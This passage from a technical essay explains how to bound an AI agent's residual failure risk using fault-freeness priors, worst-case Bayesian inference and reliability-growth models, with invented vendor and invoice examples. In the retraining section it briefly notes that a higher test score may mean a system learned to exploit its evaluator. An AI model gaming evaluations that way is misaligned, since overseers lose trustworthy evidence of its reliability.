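| 113,000 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.1 | 10 |

The months without a failure rule out only the fastest of these groups at the conventional 5% level. They rule out a mean below about 1,570 months, the same bound the rule of three gives. Longer observation would help only gradually. After about six and a half more months without a failure, the vendor could rule out a mean of 3,600 months, but not 10,000.

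Maller and Zhou's test gave a result of 10^(−11) because it assumed that any susceptible sites still in the record would fail at about the same pace as in months 3 to 7, when there were 25 failures. The absence of later failures is overwhelming evidence against susceptible sites remaining if 25 more failures were expected, but weak evidence if only 1.3 were expected.

A much larger sample would have exposed the problem. With 100,000 sites, the slow-failing group would produce about 26 failures a month, so the last failure would probably come in the last few days of the study. The test would then find little or no evidence that the follow-up was long enough. Its guarantees apply to large samples, and 1,000 sites are too few when failures are this rare.

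The newer methods do not remove the difficulty, because a mixture of fast and slow exponential groups meets their assumptions. It is light-tailed, as Xie and colleagues require, and its failures become steadily less frequent, as Yuen and Musta require. Fitting a single Weibull curve to 60 early failures gives little information about a second group that has hardly begun to fail. Yuen and Musta do at least require the analyst to state the missing assumption, by choosing the time τ after which failures are practically over. For a group with a mean of 3,600 months, τ would have to be more than 2,000 years.

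Evidence for τ has to come from outside the record. Yuen and colleagues set τ at 15 years for a group of leukemia patients because an earlier study had found that very few deaths from the disease came later. A vendor could look at how often its customers' requests repeat. If every kind of request a site will ever send comes up at least once a year, and the agent handles each kind consistently, then after a year without failures the agent has already handled most of what the site will send. The vendor can check part of this in its request logs. If sites were still sending new kinds of request in month 12, a year was not long enough.

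Knowing why the 60 sites failed would also help. If the vendor traced all the failures to one fault and knew how often its trigger occurs, it could calculate how long other sites with the same trigger should take to fail. The result would support a value of τ for this fault, but not for a fault that no site has yet encountered.

In 1986 the statistician Vern Farewell warned against using mixture models in survival analysis without good scientific reason to believe that separate groups exist, since a good fit to the data is not enough. The vendor may have good reason to believe that some customers never send the requests that caused the 60 failures, but it would need a separate reason to believe that those customers' requests cannot trigger a slower fault.

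## The probability that a single system has no faults left

A company that runs one agent at one site cannot estimate a cure fraction, because it has no other sites to compare. It can instead estimate the probability of fault-freeness, written P below, which is the probability that the agent contains no fault that could cause the failures in question. The company starts with a prior for P based on how the agent was built and checked, then updates it using the agent's record.

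P always refers to a stated class of failures. In the invented record, 60 sites had at least one failure, so the vendor's agent cannot be free of the faults behind those failures, but other kinds of failure may never have happened. As a second invented example, suppose a company uses a single agent to pay invoices and worries most that it will pay one nobody approved. The agent has handled 100,000 invoices without paying an unapproved one.

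### Fault-freeness, failure rate and survival

Engineers who assess critical software tend to favor one of two kinds of evidence. Some run realistic tests to estimate the failure rate, while others use proofs and inspections to argue that the software has no defects. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, relate both to the probability that a system survives its planned use without failing. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to act, such as one invoice. If a faulty system fails with probability q on each demand, and demands are independent, the probability of surviving T demands is:

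S(T) = P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^T

This has the same form as the mixture cure model, except that P is now a degree of belief about one system instead of a share of many systems. The second term shrinks toward zero as T grows, but the first does not, so the chance of surviving any number of demands is at least P.

Bertolino and Strigini calculate the survival probability for three systems that are certain to be faulty, so P is zero. The first is a reactor protection system that has to act twice a year for 30 years. The second is on 400 airliners that each make 300 flights a year for 30 years, and the third is in a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years.

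| System | Lifetime demands | q = 1 in a billion | q = 1 in 10 million | q = 1 in 100,000 | q = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 60 | >0.9999 | >0.9999 | 0.9994 | 0.94 |
| Airliner | 3.6 million | 0.996 | 0.70 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Car | 3 billion | 0.05 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Tests that show a failure probability below one in 1,000 give the reactor a 94% chance of a lifetime without failure, but even a bound of one in a billion gives the car only a 5% chance. If the manufacturer could justify a P of 0.9, the chance would be at least 90% in every cell of the table. An AI agent that handles thousands of requests a day is closer to the car than to the reactor.

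P also depends less on the operational profile than a failure rate does. If the invoice agent is fault-free for every kind of invoice the company might receive, it remains so when the mix changes. New kinds of invoice would require a new argument.

But P doesn't measure how often the system would fail if it had a fault. Bertolino and Strigini give two examples of software developed to very high standards. The Space Shuttle's first software had a bug with a greater than 1 in 100 chance of causing a synchronization error at startup, and the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. A single realistic test can reveal a defect like the Ariane 5's, so testing is useful even when P is high.

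### The worst-case prior

To combine P with a failure-free record, an assessor must also judge how likely each possible failure rate is if the system is faulty. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can judge this well. People judge probabilities accurately when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do, but an expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

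Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem by using the worst prior consistent with a few stated beliefs. Strigini and Povyakalo use P as the only stated belief.

Suppose the system has handled n demands without a failure and must now handle m more. The worst prior turns out to have just two points, with probability P on a failure rate of zero and 1 − P on a single other rate, q. If a faulty system could have several different rates, the clean record would count most heavily against the high ones. The assessor's belief would shift toward the low ones, and the forecast would improve. With only one possible rate, no such shift can happen. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that, among all priors that make the clean record equally likely, the one with a single rate gives the lowest chance of surviving the next m demands. That chance is:

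R = [P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^n]

The remaining step is to find the q that makes R smallest, which lies between the extremes of 0 and 1. If q were close to 1, a faulty system would have failed almost immediately, so the clean record would practically prove that the system has no faults. If q were close to 0, the system would probably survive the next m demands even with a fault.

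When future exposure equals past exposure, the answer is a simple formula. Write s for (1 − q)^n, the chance that a faulty system would have produced the clean record. Then:

R = [P + (1 − P) × s²] / [P + (1 − P) × s]

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = √P / (1 + √P). Substituting this back gives the smallest possible value of R:

R = 2√P / (1 + √P)

A P of 0.5 guarantees at least a 0.83 chance of another equally long period without failure, and a P of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.97. For the invoice agent with a P of 0.5, the failure rate that makes this chance lowest is about 0.88 per 100,000 invoices. A faulty agent with that rate had a 41% chance of processing the first 100,000 invoices without failure, and is more likely than not to fail in the next 100,000. A P of only one in nine would guarantee at least a 50% chance of lasting as long again, the same chance that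 Littlewood and Strigini obtained from a flat prior.

A prior that looks cautious can give a much more optimistic prediction than the worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo consider an assessor who assumes that, if the system is faulty, every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Before any testing this seems very pessimistic, because a faulty system would fail on half of all demands on average. But a clean record quickly rules out most of those rates. With a P of 0.5, the invoice agent's chance of handling another 100,000 invoices without a failure would be 99.9995%, compared with 83% in the worst case. Almost all of the difference comes from assuming that every failure probability is equally likely, and the company has no evidence for that.

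The tolerance for "effectively stopped" is a number of expected failures, so checking it requires a separate calculation with its own worst failure rate. If P is 0.9, the invoice agent's expected failures over the next 100,000 invoices are at most 0.04, so a tolerance of 0.1 would allow about 250,000 more invoices. If P is 0.5, it would allow about 36,000. The rule of three would allow only about 3,300, but it uses no prior belief and gives a 95% bound instead of an average. Much of the improvement over the rule of three therefore depends on whether the company can justify its value of P.

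### How the guarantee weakens over longer periods

The guarantee weakens as the company plans further ahead. The table gives the lowest probability that the invoice agent, having processed 100,000 invoices without making an unapproved payment, will continue to make none.

| Future invoices | P = 0.1 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| 100,000 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
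| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 10 million | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.905 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Over a long enough period, the guarantee falls back to P, as if the company had never tested the agent, because the worst failure rate depends on the planning period. For 10 million invoices and a P of 0.5, the worst rate is about one failure per 1.9 million invoices. An agent with that rate would have had a 95% chance of handling the first 100,000 invoices without failing, so the clean record is almost no evidence against that rate. Yet the agent would produce about five failures in the next 10 million invoices.

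This is the slow-failing group from the discussion of follow-up, applied to a single system. Here, however, P sets a lower limit above zero on the forecast chance that the system survives indefinitely.

### Why the same prior cannot show that a system is fault-free

The worst prior for one question may be favorable for another. Suppose the company takes the two-point prior that is worst for the question about the next 100,000 invoices and uses it to update its belief that the agent is fault-free. The updated probability is √P, so a P of 0.5 would rise to 0.71 and a P of 0.9 to 0.95.

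Neither figure is conservative. The prior that makes the probability of having no faults as low as possible puts the remaining 1 − P on a failure rate barely above zero. A faulty agent would then almost certainly have produced the clean record too, so the record would leave P at 0.5 or 0.9. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using their prior for any quantity other than the survival probability. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows the same mistake with self-driving cars, where using the prior that was worst for a different reliability measure made the results too optimistic.

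In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2015), Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how far testing can raise P in the true worst case. Their assessor begins with a P of 0.9 and believes there is a 5% chance that the failure probability is above one in 1,000. After 1,000 tests without a failure, P rises to 0.929, and after 10,000 it reaches 0.947. It never gets much higher, because the tests can rule out only the 5% above one in 1,000. The remaining 5% covers failure probabilities between zero and one in 1,000, and all of it may fall on values too low for any realistic amount of testing to detect.

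Zhao and Littlewood's group considers this result too pessimistic to be useful and suggests excluding priors that few reasonable people would hold. For example, an assessor would rarely have reason to concentrate belief on one exact nonzero failure rate. The group therefore tried smooth priors from a standard mathematical family, starting with a P of 0.5 and a 1% chance that the failure probability was above one in 1,000. After 100,000 tests without a failure, P rose to 0.96, compared with 0.505 in the unrestricted worst case. But the group concedes that a regulator could reasonably reject the choice of family. The gain comes from assuming that very low failure rates are unlikely, which the tests cannot show.

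### Where P could come from

One possible source for an estimate of P is a developer's record with similar products. If most of the developer's earlier systems never failed in long use, a new system from the same process might also be fault-free. Littlewood and Wright found that such records increase confidence only modestly. Estimating P from them is also difficult because nobody can be certain that the earlier systems were fault-free.

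To avoid this problem, Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that the assessor assign P to a very low failure rate that the earlier products' records can support, instead of to a rate of exactly zero. The forecast is nearly the same as long as the system's planned exposure is so short that a failure at that rate would be very unlikely. Over a longer period, the guaranteed probability would eventually fall below P.

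Proof and inspection are another source of evidence that a system has no faults left. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that aircraft software certification already works this way. The DO-178C standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of the four levels they compare. Meeting these objectives does not directly measure a failure rate, but it may increase confidence that the software has no dangerous faults.

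To turn that confidence into a number, Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a group of objectives would ever fail because of a flaw those objectives should have prevented. They also suggest counting how many certified systems have never had such a failure. They acknowledge that both methods have weaknesses. The first relies on experts who may never have had the feedback that makes forecasters accurate, and the second can count a system as fault-free when it has a fault that rarely causes failures.

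A formal proof doesn't make P equal to 1. As Bertolino and Strigini explain, a proof can show that a program matches its written specification, but the specification may be wrong and the computer may not behave as the proof assumes. They recommend collecting statistics on how often similar proofs have missed defects. In 1998 they found that nobody was doing so, and in 2013 Strigini and Povyakalo wrote that evidence of how well development methods work was still not widely available.

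Simplicity can also support a high P. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of a program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs yes or no. They consider a P above 0.9 plausible if the program has only a few lines of code and engineers have checked it with great care.

Testing can raise P quickly if every possible fault would cause failures at some known minimum rate, y. After n demands without a failure, the probability of fault-freeness is then at least:

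P / [P + (1 − P) × (1 − y)^n]

With a P of 0.5 and a minimum rate of one in 1,000, this gives a probability of 0.73 after 1,000 demands and 0.99995 after 10,000. The minimum rate plays the same role as the time τ in tests of follow-up, by which practically all susceptible units have failed, and it is just as hard to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo note that experiments can hardly show that an event nobody has ever seen is impossible. The invoice company might be able to justify a minimum rate for a fault that it knew could affect only the month-end routine, which runs every month, but not for faults that depend on the wording of an invoice.

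### The objection that large AI systems always have faults

If P is zero, the worst-case guarantee for another period of equal length is also zero. A P of 1% raises it to only 18%. So the method is of little use for a system that almost certainly has faults, which probably describes most large AI systems. Bertolino and Strigini thought that telephone exchanges and word processors were so complex that they had a negligible chance of being free of defects. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, say the same of self-driving cars, because the cars' software relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task.

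The usual reply is to make a narrower claim. Bertolino and Strigini consider a high P plausible when it concerns a single kind of failure that a formal proof rules out. The invoice company could not show that its agent never misreads an invoice, but it could put a short guard program between the agent and the bank to refuse any payment without a matching approval. The company would then claim only that the guard program has no faults that let unapproved payments through.

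A guard helps even if the agent itself is unreliable. Zhao and Littlewood's group describes a 2012 result by Littlewood and Rushby for a complex system backed up by a simple one. If the complex system's failures are no more likely when the simple one is faulty, then:

probability that both fail on a demand ≤ (failure probability of the complex system) × (1 − P of the simple system)

This assumes the worst case, in which a faulty guard fails whenever the agent does. Suppose the agent attempts an unapproved payment on one invoice in 10,000, and the guard has a P of 0.9. The probability of an unapproved payment is then at most one in 100,000 per invoice. Over a million invoices, there would be up to ten unapproved payments on average, but at least a 90% chance of none. The average can be this high because a faulty guard, though unlikely, might stop none of the agent's roughly 100 attempts.

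The 2020 study of self-driving cars by Zhao, Salako and colleagues uses a similar design to justify strong prior beliefs. A car's safety subsystem may only have to bring the car to a safe stop, so engineers might be able to build it without machine learning and check it with conventional methods.

Narrowing the claim leaves other failures uncovered, such as an approved payment to the wrong supplier. The guard also needs the right specification. If the agent can create approval records itself, a guard that correctly checks for those records will still let unapproved payments through. For a requirement such as "never give misleading advice", it may be impossible to write a short program that recognizes a violation.

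### After a failure

A single failure shows that the system is not free of faults that cause that class of failure, so P drops to zero. If P was the assessor's only stated belief, the worst-case probability of surviving any further demands does too, however long the system ran beforehand. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this apparent fragility. When a product that people thought was free of design faults fails in a way that may come from one, engineers usually withdraw it until they find the cause, and a repair creates a new product with a new prior.

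An assessor who wants to keep using the unrepaired system needs additional beliefs about low but nonzero failure rates. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how strongly these beliefs affect the assessment. Suppose the assessor believed from the start that the failure probability might be between one in a million and one in 100,000. After a failure, a long enough run of successes can raise the guaranteed chance of surviving the next 10,000 demands to at most about 0.90. If the upper end of that range is one in 1,000 instead, the limit is about 0.00005.

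They also compare the worst case with a uniform (flat) prior. To be 99% confident that the next 46 demands will succeed, an assessor with the uniform prior needs 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 with one failure. A second assessor accepts only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of the failure probability: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. In the worst case, this assessor needs 46,861 demands without a failure, or 52,320 with one.

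The worst-case method adds more caution when failures contradict a strong prior belief. The 2020 study's example uses the earlier assessor, who was 90% sure that a self-driving car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. If the cars cause 43 fatalities and the assessor wants 95% confidence that their fatality rate is at least 20% below the human rate, the method requires 78.9 billion miles of driving, compared with 6.4 billion for a uniform prior and 5.0 billion in RAND's calculation.

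### When tests are correlated

All these results treat demands as independent, but an AI agent's failures may cluster. Similar requests may arrive together, or an early mistake may corrupt the agent's memory and cause more. Salako and Zhao use a model with two unknowns, the overall failure probability and the probability that a failure is followed by another. If the second is higher, outcomes are positively correlated, so failures and successes both tend to come in runs.

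In the extreme case, every outcome repeats the one before. A system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 would have a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of never failing during a test, however long the test lasted. If the assessor gives this case any weight and rules out the possibility that the system has no faults, a long clean record can eventually reduce confidence in the system. Each additional success makes the whole record slightly less likely for a system with a low failure rate and independent outcomes, but does not change its likelihood for a system whose outcomes always repeat. In practice, successes could repeat like this because the test cases were all easy, or because the program that checked the results missed the failures.

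Allowing for fault-freeness prevents this decline, because a fault-free system also explains a clean record of any length. Write c for the prior probability that outcomes are positively correlated, and b for the highest acceptable failure probability. In Salako and Zhao's worst case, confidence that the failure probability is below b levels off at:

P / [P + (1 − b) × c]

If an assessor is 70% sure that a reactor protection system is fault-free and gives a 10% probability to its test outcomes being correlated, confidence that the system is fault-free can never exceed about 87.5%, no matter how many tests succeed. To exceed that limit, the assessor would need separate evidence that the outcomes do not depend on each other.

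Small doubts about whether tests are independent can matter greatly when the system is unlikely to be fault-free. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor has seen 100,000 tests without a failure, and the prior allows a low failure rate but not zero. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is about one in 21,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated, the bound rises to one in ten.

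A few failures can eventually strengthen the conclusion that a system's failure rate is low. A record with both successes and failures rules out the extreme case in which every outcome is the same, so confidence in a low failure rate can approach certainty as more successes follow, although this may take a very large number of them. The failures also rule out the claim that the system is fault-free.

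### When the log omits the type of failure

An incomplete log can also make an estimate that is meant to be conservative too optimistic. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned maneuver or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous maneuver (a false negative). They ask what happens if the log records each failure but not which kind it was.

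In one example, an assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor makes no more than about one error in 9 billion classifications, and wants 95% confidence in a chosen upper limit on its error rate. As long as the monitor never fails, the missing detail makes no difference, because every version of the calculation requires the same number of classifications.

After one failure, the results differ depending on whether the assessor knows the type of error. Suppose the monitor has made about 900 billion correct classifications before its first error. An assessor who doesn't know the type would need about 10 billion more correct classifications to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows the type, and believes that neither type can have a probability below one in 10^15, would need about 10 trillion more. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each making ten classifications a second, would have to drive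 nonstop for nearly four months to make that many.

An assessor who knows whether a failure was a false positive or a false negative, but has set a minimum only for the two error rates combined, can never regain confidence after it. The prior then allows, for example, that an accurate monitor makes only false positives. If the monitor produces a false negative, the worst-case interpretation is that it is not accurate, and later successes cannot reverse that conclusion. If the log omits failure types, the calculation leaves out this possibility and gives a more favorable answer than the full evidence would.

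The size of the gap matters more than the exact numbers, because Salako and Muhammad chose the targets for illustration and did not derive them from accident rates. They also assume that someone has labeled each decision correctly. Interventions are hard to label because, if the car brakes and nothing happens, an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to know whether it was necessary.

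For existing logs that don't record failure types, they suggest repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result. With two failures of unknown type, the assessor would consider two false positives, two false negatives, and one of each. If the prior sets a minimum only for the combined error rate, the lowest result is zero, so after a failure, a log without failure types cannot support any confidence in the monitor.

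## Estimating what remains while faults are being fixed

After an agent fails, most operators look for the cause, change a prompt, a tool or the model, and redeploy it. The agent's record then covers several versions of the system, and the operator cares most about the latest one, which has the shortest history. Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name "reliability growth".

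### Why failures become rarer

Suppose each fault i causes failures at its own constant rate λ_i, and engineers remove a fault the first time it causes a failure. The fault is still present after exposure t with probability e^(−λ_i × t), so the expected failure rate at that point is:

λ(t) = sum over all faults of λ_i × e^(−λ_i × t)

Frequent faults drop out of the sum quickly. A fault that causes one failure a month has almost no chance of lasting a year, while a fault that causes one failure every 50 years has a 98% chance. Early repairs therefore improve reliability much more than later ones, even if the engineers work equally well throughout.

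How rarely the remaining faults cause failures depends on how widely the faults' failure rates differ. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, cite a 1984 study by Adams as evidence that the rates of individual faults can differ by several orders of magnitude and can be very small. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, describes a pattern that Adams reported and credited to R. W. Phillips of IBM. The number of faults at each rate was proportional to an inverse power of that rate, so faults that rarely caused failures greatly outnumbered those that often did.

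For example, a program's faults, ranked from most to least frequent, might have rates that fall with the square of the rank. If the first fault causes a failure every day, the tenth does so every 100 days and the hundredth every 27 years. If the program had thousands of faults, removing the 99 most frequent would still leave a failure about every 100 days, because the rates of the rare ones add up.

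### Two models that agree until the data run out

To forecast future failures, an analyst usually fits a curve to the past ones. The Jelinski-Moranda model of 1972 assumes that the system starts with N faults, all with the same rate b. Each repair lowers the total failure rate by b, and the expected number of failures by time t is:

N × (1 − e^(−b × t))

The Goel-Okumoto model of 1979 has the same curve but treats the number of faults as random, with mean N. In both models the total is finite, so failures eventually end. The Musa-Okumoto model of 1984 has no such limit. Its expected number of failures keeps growing, though ever more slowly:

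a × ln(1 + c × t)

Suppose an agent under repair at first fails ten times a month and has failed 40 times by the end of month 8. Both kinds of curve can match these figures. The table uses N = 50 and b = 0.2 for Goel-Okumoto, and a = 31.8 and c = 0.314 for Musa-Okumoto.

| End of month | Total failures, Goel-Okumoto | Total failures, Musa-Okumoto | Failures per month, Goel-Okumoto | Failures per month, Musa-Okumoto |
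|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 39.9 | 40.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 49.1 | 63.2 | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 49.9 | 76.5 | 0.017 | 0.90 |

Over the eight months of data, the two models' totals never differ by more than two failures, which is well within chance variation. For two years later, one model predicts a failure every five years and the other predicts nearly one a month. The models would give an operator opposite answers about whether failures had effectively stopped, and the operator could not tell from the data which was right.

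Trying more models does not solve this. Miller proved that if inputs arrive at random from an unchanging operational profile and every repair is perfect, the failure rate must be "completely monotone", which means that it falls, the fall slows, the slowing itself slows, and so on through every further derivative. But virtually any curve with this property could be the failure rate of some collection of faults. Miller also found no sharp distinction between models with finite and infinite totals when the data cover a limited period. A model with an infinite total can even fit data from a finite one better than the true model does.

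*Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability* (Miller, 1988) shows how little an analyst may learn from failure data. Miller generated failures at a constant rate of one every two time units, up to time 100, and compared them with a constant-rate line and a Musa-Okumoto curve. Both would probably have passed a statistical test, but over the next 100 units the line predicts 50 failures and the curve about 27. The analyst could not have told whether the software was improving.

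In a paper included in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991), Miller and Ariela Sofer conclude that prediction from any single parametric family "cannot be justified". They instead fit only the curve's general shape, then calculate the highest and lowest paths it could take from there. In the Goel-Okumoto column above, the rate at month 8 is 2.0 failures a month and is falling by 0.4 a month. If the analyst assumes only that the rate keeps falling or stays level, and that the fall never speeds up, the next two years could bring anywhere from 5 to 48 failures. Requiring more of the rate's derivatives to alternate in sign narrows that range, but those derivatives are difficult to estimate from a few dozen failures.

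### Self-driving cars: one set of data, two conclusions

The best-known test of these models on AI uses California's disengagement reports. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) analyzed 479 disengagements among 482 cars from four companies over the two years to November 2019. They modeled each car's disengagement rate as its daily mileage times a baseline that could change over time. For the baseline, they tried the Musa-Okumoto curve, two curves that level off at a finite total (Gompertz and Weibull) and a flexible spline.

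Pan and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in 2026 with a simpler model. They added up each company's disengagements and miles by month and estimated a constant monthly percentage change. The intervals in the table are approximate 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles, start to end (Hong and colleagues) | Change per month (Pan and colleagues) |
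|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.1 to 0.05 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.2 to 0.05 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 10 to 0.1 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | constant at 0.6 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Hong and colleagues describe a declining trend for Waymo, while Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring and not report progress. Their estimates are fairly close, since a fall of 2% a month adds up to almost 40% over two years, but the analyses differ mainly in their uncertainty. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as expected under a Poisson model, and once Pan and colleagues corrected for this, they could not distinguish the trend from zero.

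Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is also less certain than it looks. In the first 200 days, all of its disengagements came from two cars that drove very little, so the starting rate is based on very few miles.

Waymo's data also illustrate Miller's result. On the score that Hong and colleagues used to compare models, the Gompertz curve beat the Musa-Okumoto curve by only 0.08 points, a negligible difference. Yet under the fitted Gompertz curve, a Waymo car that drove 1,000 miles a day forever after the study would disengage only about 26 more times, while under a Musa-Okumoto curve it would keep disengaging indefinitely.

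Even if disengagements were certainly declining, that would not show that the cars were becoming safer. A disengagement happens when the technology fails or when the test driver decides it is unsafe to let the car continue. Pan and colleagues call disengagements a "human-gated surrogate" because they miss dangerous driving that nobody interrupts. The rate could fall because the software improved, because drivers came to trust it, or because the company chose easier roads. The data did not include speed or type of road, so Hong and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Operators who count how often people override an AI agent have the same problem.

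### A worst-case bound from the number of faults

If the data cannot identify the right curve, an analyst can look for a limit that holds for all the candidate curves. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield found a limit that requires only an estimate of N, the number of faults at the start.

A fault with rate λ contributes λ × e^(−λ × t) to the expected failure rate after exposure t. If λ is high, the engineers have almost certainly found and removed the fault. If λ is low, the fault is probably still there but rarely matters. The worst rate lies in between. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives:

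(1 − λ × t) × e^(−λ × t) = 0, so λ = 1/t

At that rate, the contribution is 1/(e × t), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more on average, whatever its true rate, so for N faults:

λ(t) ≤ N / (e × t)

Suppose the vendor's agent started with 10 faults, and the vendor has been fixing them during 10,000 site-months of use. The expected failure rate is at most 10 / (e × 10,000) failures per site-month, or about 3.7 per 10,000 site-months. This bound doesn't depend on when failures occurred, so the vendor can apply it without waiting for a period with no failures.

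At the bound, the vendor should expect about four failures over 11,280 site-months, or 2.7 if it keeps repairing faults as they appear. Both figures are still far above its tolerance of 0.1. Reaching the tolerance would take about 415,000 site-months, or 35 years with 1,000 sites. For a kind of failure that has never occurred, N can be below one, in which case it is effectively the prior probability that a fault exists. If the vendor could justify an N of 0.24, it would meet its tolerance after 10,000 site-months.

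The bound applies to the average failure rate across possible outcomes, so the actual rate can be higher. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) explain in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* that a fault with the worst rate has a 37% chance of surviving, in which case it causes failures at the full rate of 1/t. If all 10 of the agent's faults had this rate, there would be a 53% chance that at least four survived, enough to put the actual rate above the bound, and a 12% chance that six or more survived. An operator who wants a cautious figure should therefore add a margin.

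In other respects the bound is pessimistic, because real faults don't all share the worst possible rate. If their rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too high.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several records of software failures. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most times between failures were longer than the bound required. The clearest exception came from a fault that a repair had introduced. For a type of telephone switch, the average time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the minimum the bound allows, but it fell again after long use. They think it fell because new switches went into service at sites that used them differently.

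These comparisons test the bound less severely than a real forecast would. Bishop and Bloomfield already knew how many faults had appeared, and where the true total was unknown, they set N at about 1.5 times that number. An operator has to choose N at the start. In conventional software, the size of the program helps engineers estimate N, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate the number of faults in a language model.

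### When the repair is retraining

The bound assumes that the operational profile is stable, that developers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged. Correcting a broken tool or adding a rule that blocks a forbidden action may come close to meeting these assumptions, but retraining the model often does not.

Bishop and Bloomfield allow for slow diagnosis. If a fault causes d failures on average before anyone removes it, the bound becomes N × d / (e × t). A monitor that catches 40% of failures gives a d of 2.5, so the bound for the vendor's 10 faults rises to 9.2 failures per 10,000 site-months. If engineers had to see 20 examples of a failure before retraining fixed it, the bound would be 74.

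They also argue that a faulty repair makes little difference in the long run. A new fault that enters at exposure t_c contributes at most 1 / (e × (t − t_c)), which approaches the maximum for an original fault as use continues. In the short run, a new fault can matter a great deal. If the vendor retrains its agent after 9,000 site-months and introduces one new fault, that fault has been exposed to only 1,000 site-months of use by the 10,000 mark. Its maximum contribution is then 3.7 per 10,000, the same as the combined maximum for the ten original faults.

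Repeated retraining can keep a system from ever reaching the long run. If each monthly update adds one fault that use will eventually expose, the 1,000 sites together will settle at no fewer than one failure a month, however carefully the vendor fixes each fault. That is more than 100 times the rate the vendor tolerates.

Retraining can also change the rates of faults that nobody was trying to fix, because it may alter all the model's weights. Pan and colleagues warn that an update to a self-improving system can degrade earlier capabilities, and that a higher test score may only mean that the system has learned to exploit the evaluator. In such cases there is no fixed list of N faults, so the bound has no clear meaning. The bound is better suited to the software around a model, where engineers can identify a defect and check that it is gone.

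### How long to test after a repair

Littlewood and Wright considered how much testing a repaired system needs, using the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The requirement was 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Starting from a flat prior, this takes 4,602 simulated demands without a failure. If the software fails during the test, engineers have to find and remove the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test.

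That gives no credit for earlier successes, which sounds strict. But it also ignores the failure, which is evidence that the software is worse than people had hoped.

Littlewood and Wright instead count all demands and all failures so far. The software meets the requirement after a total of 6,635 demands if it has failed once, and after 8,402 if it has failed twice. If the first failure occurs on demand 1,000, the repaired software must handle another 5,635 without failing, which is more than the original test required. If the first failure occurs on the last demand of the original test, it must handle only 2,033 more.

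They prefer a rule based on the chance of getting through a stated amount of future use, since that is what the operator cares about. Under this rule, the test after a failure is always longer than the one before it, even if the failure came at the very end. For continuous operation with a flat prior, the chance of no failure during a further exposure t₀, after j failures in exposure t, is:

(t / (t + t₀))^(j + 1)

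The choice makes a large difference for the single agent that failed four times in 12 months, most recently at the end of month 7. Suppose its owner made a repair after each failure. If the whole record counts, the chance of another 12 months without a failure is (12/24)^5, or 3%. If the last repair is treated as the start of a new system, only the five months since then count, and the chance is 5/17, or 29%.

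Neither figure is a reliable limit. The 3% is calculated as if the four repairs made no difference. Littlewood and Wright defend this because nobody knows how much each fault contributed to the failure rate. But they acknowledge that their rule is not cautious enough in one respect, since it assumes that a repair never makes the system worse, and they had no satisfactory model of repairs that do. This is a serious gap when an agent's owner retrains the whole model. The owner should also test the new version on fresh cases, because a model trained on its past failures may pass the old ones without having improved in general.

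### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

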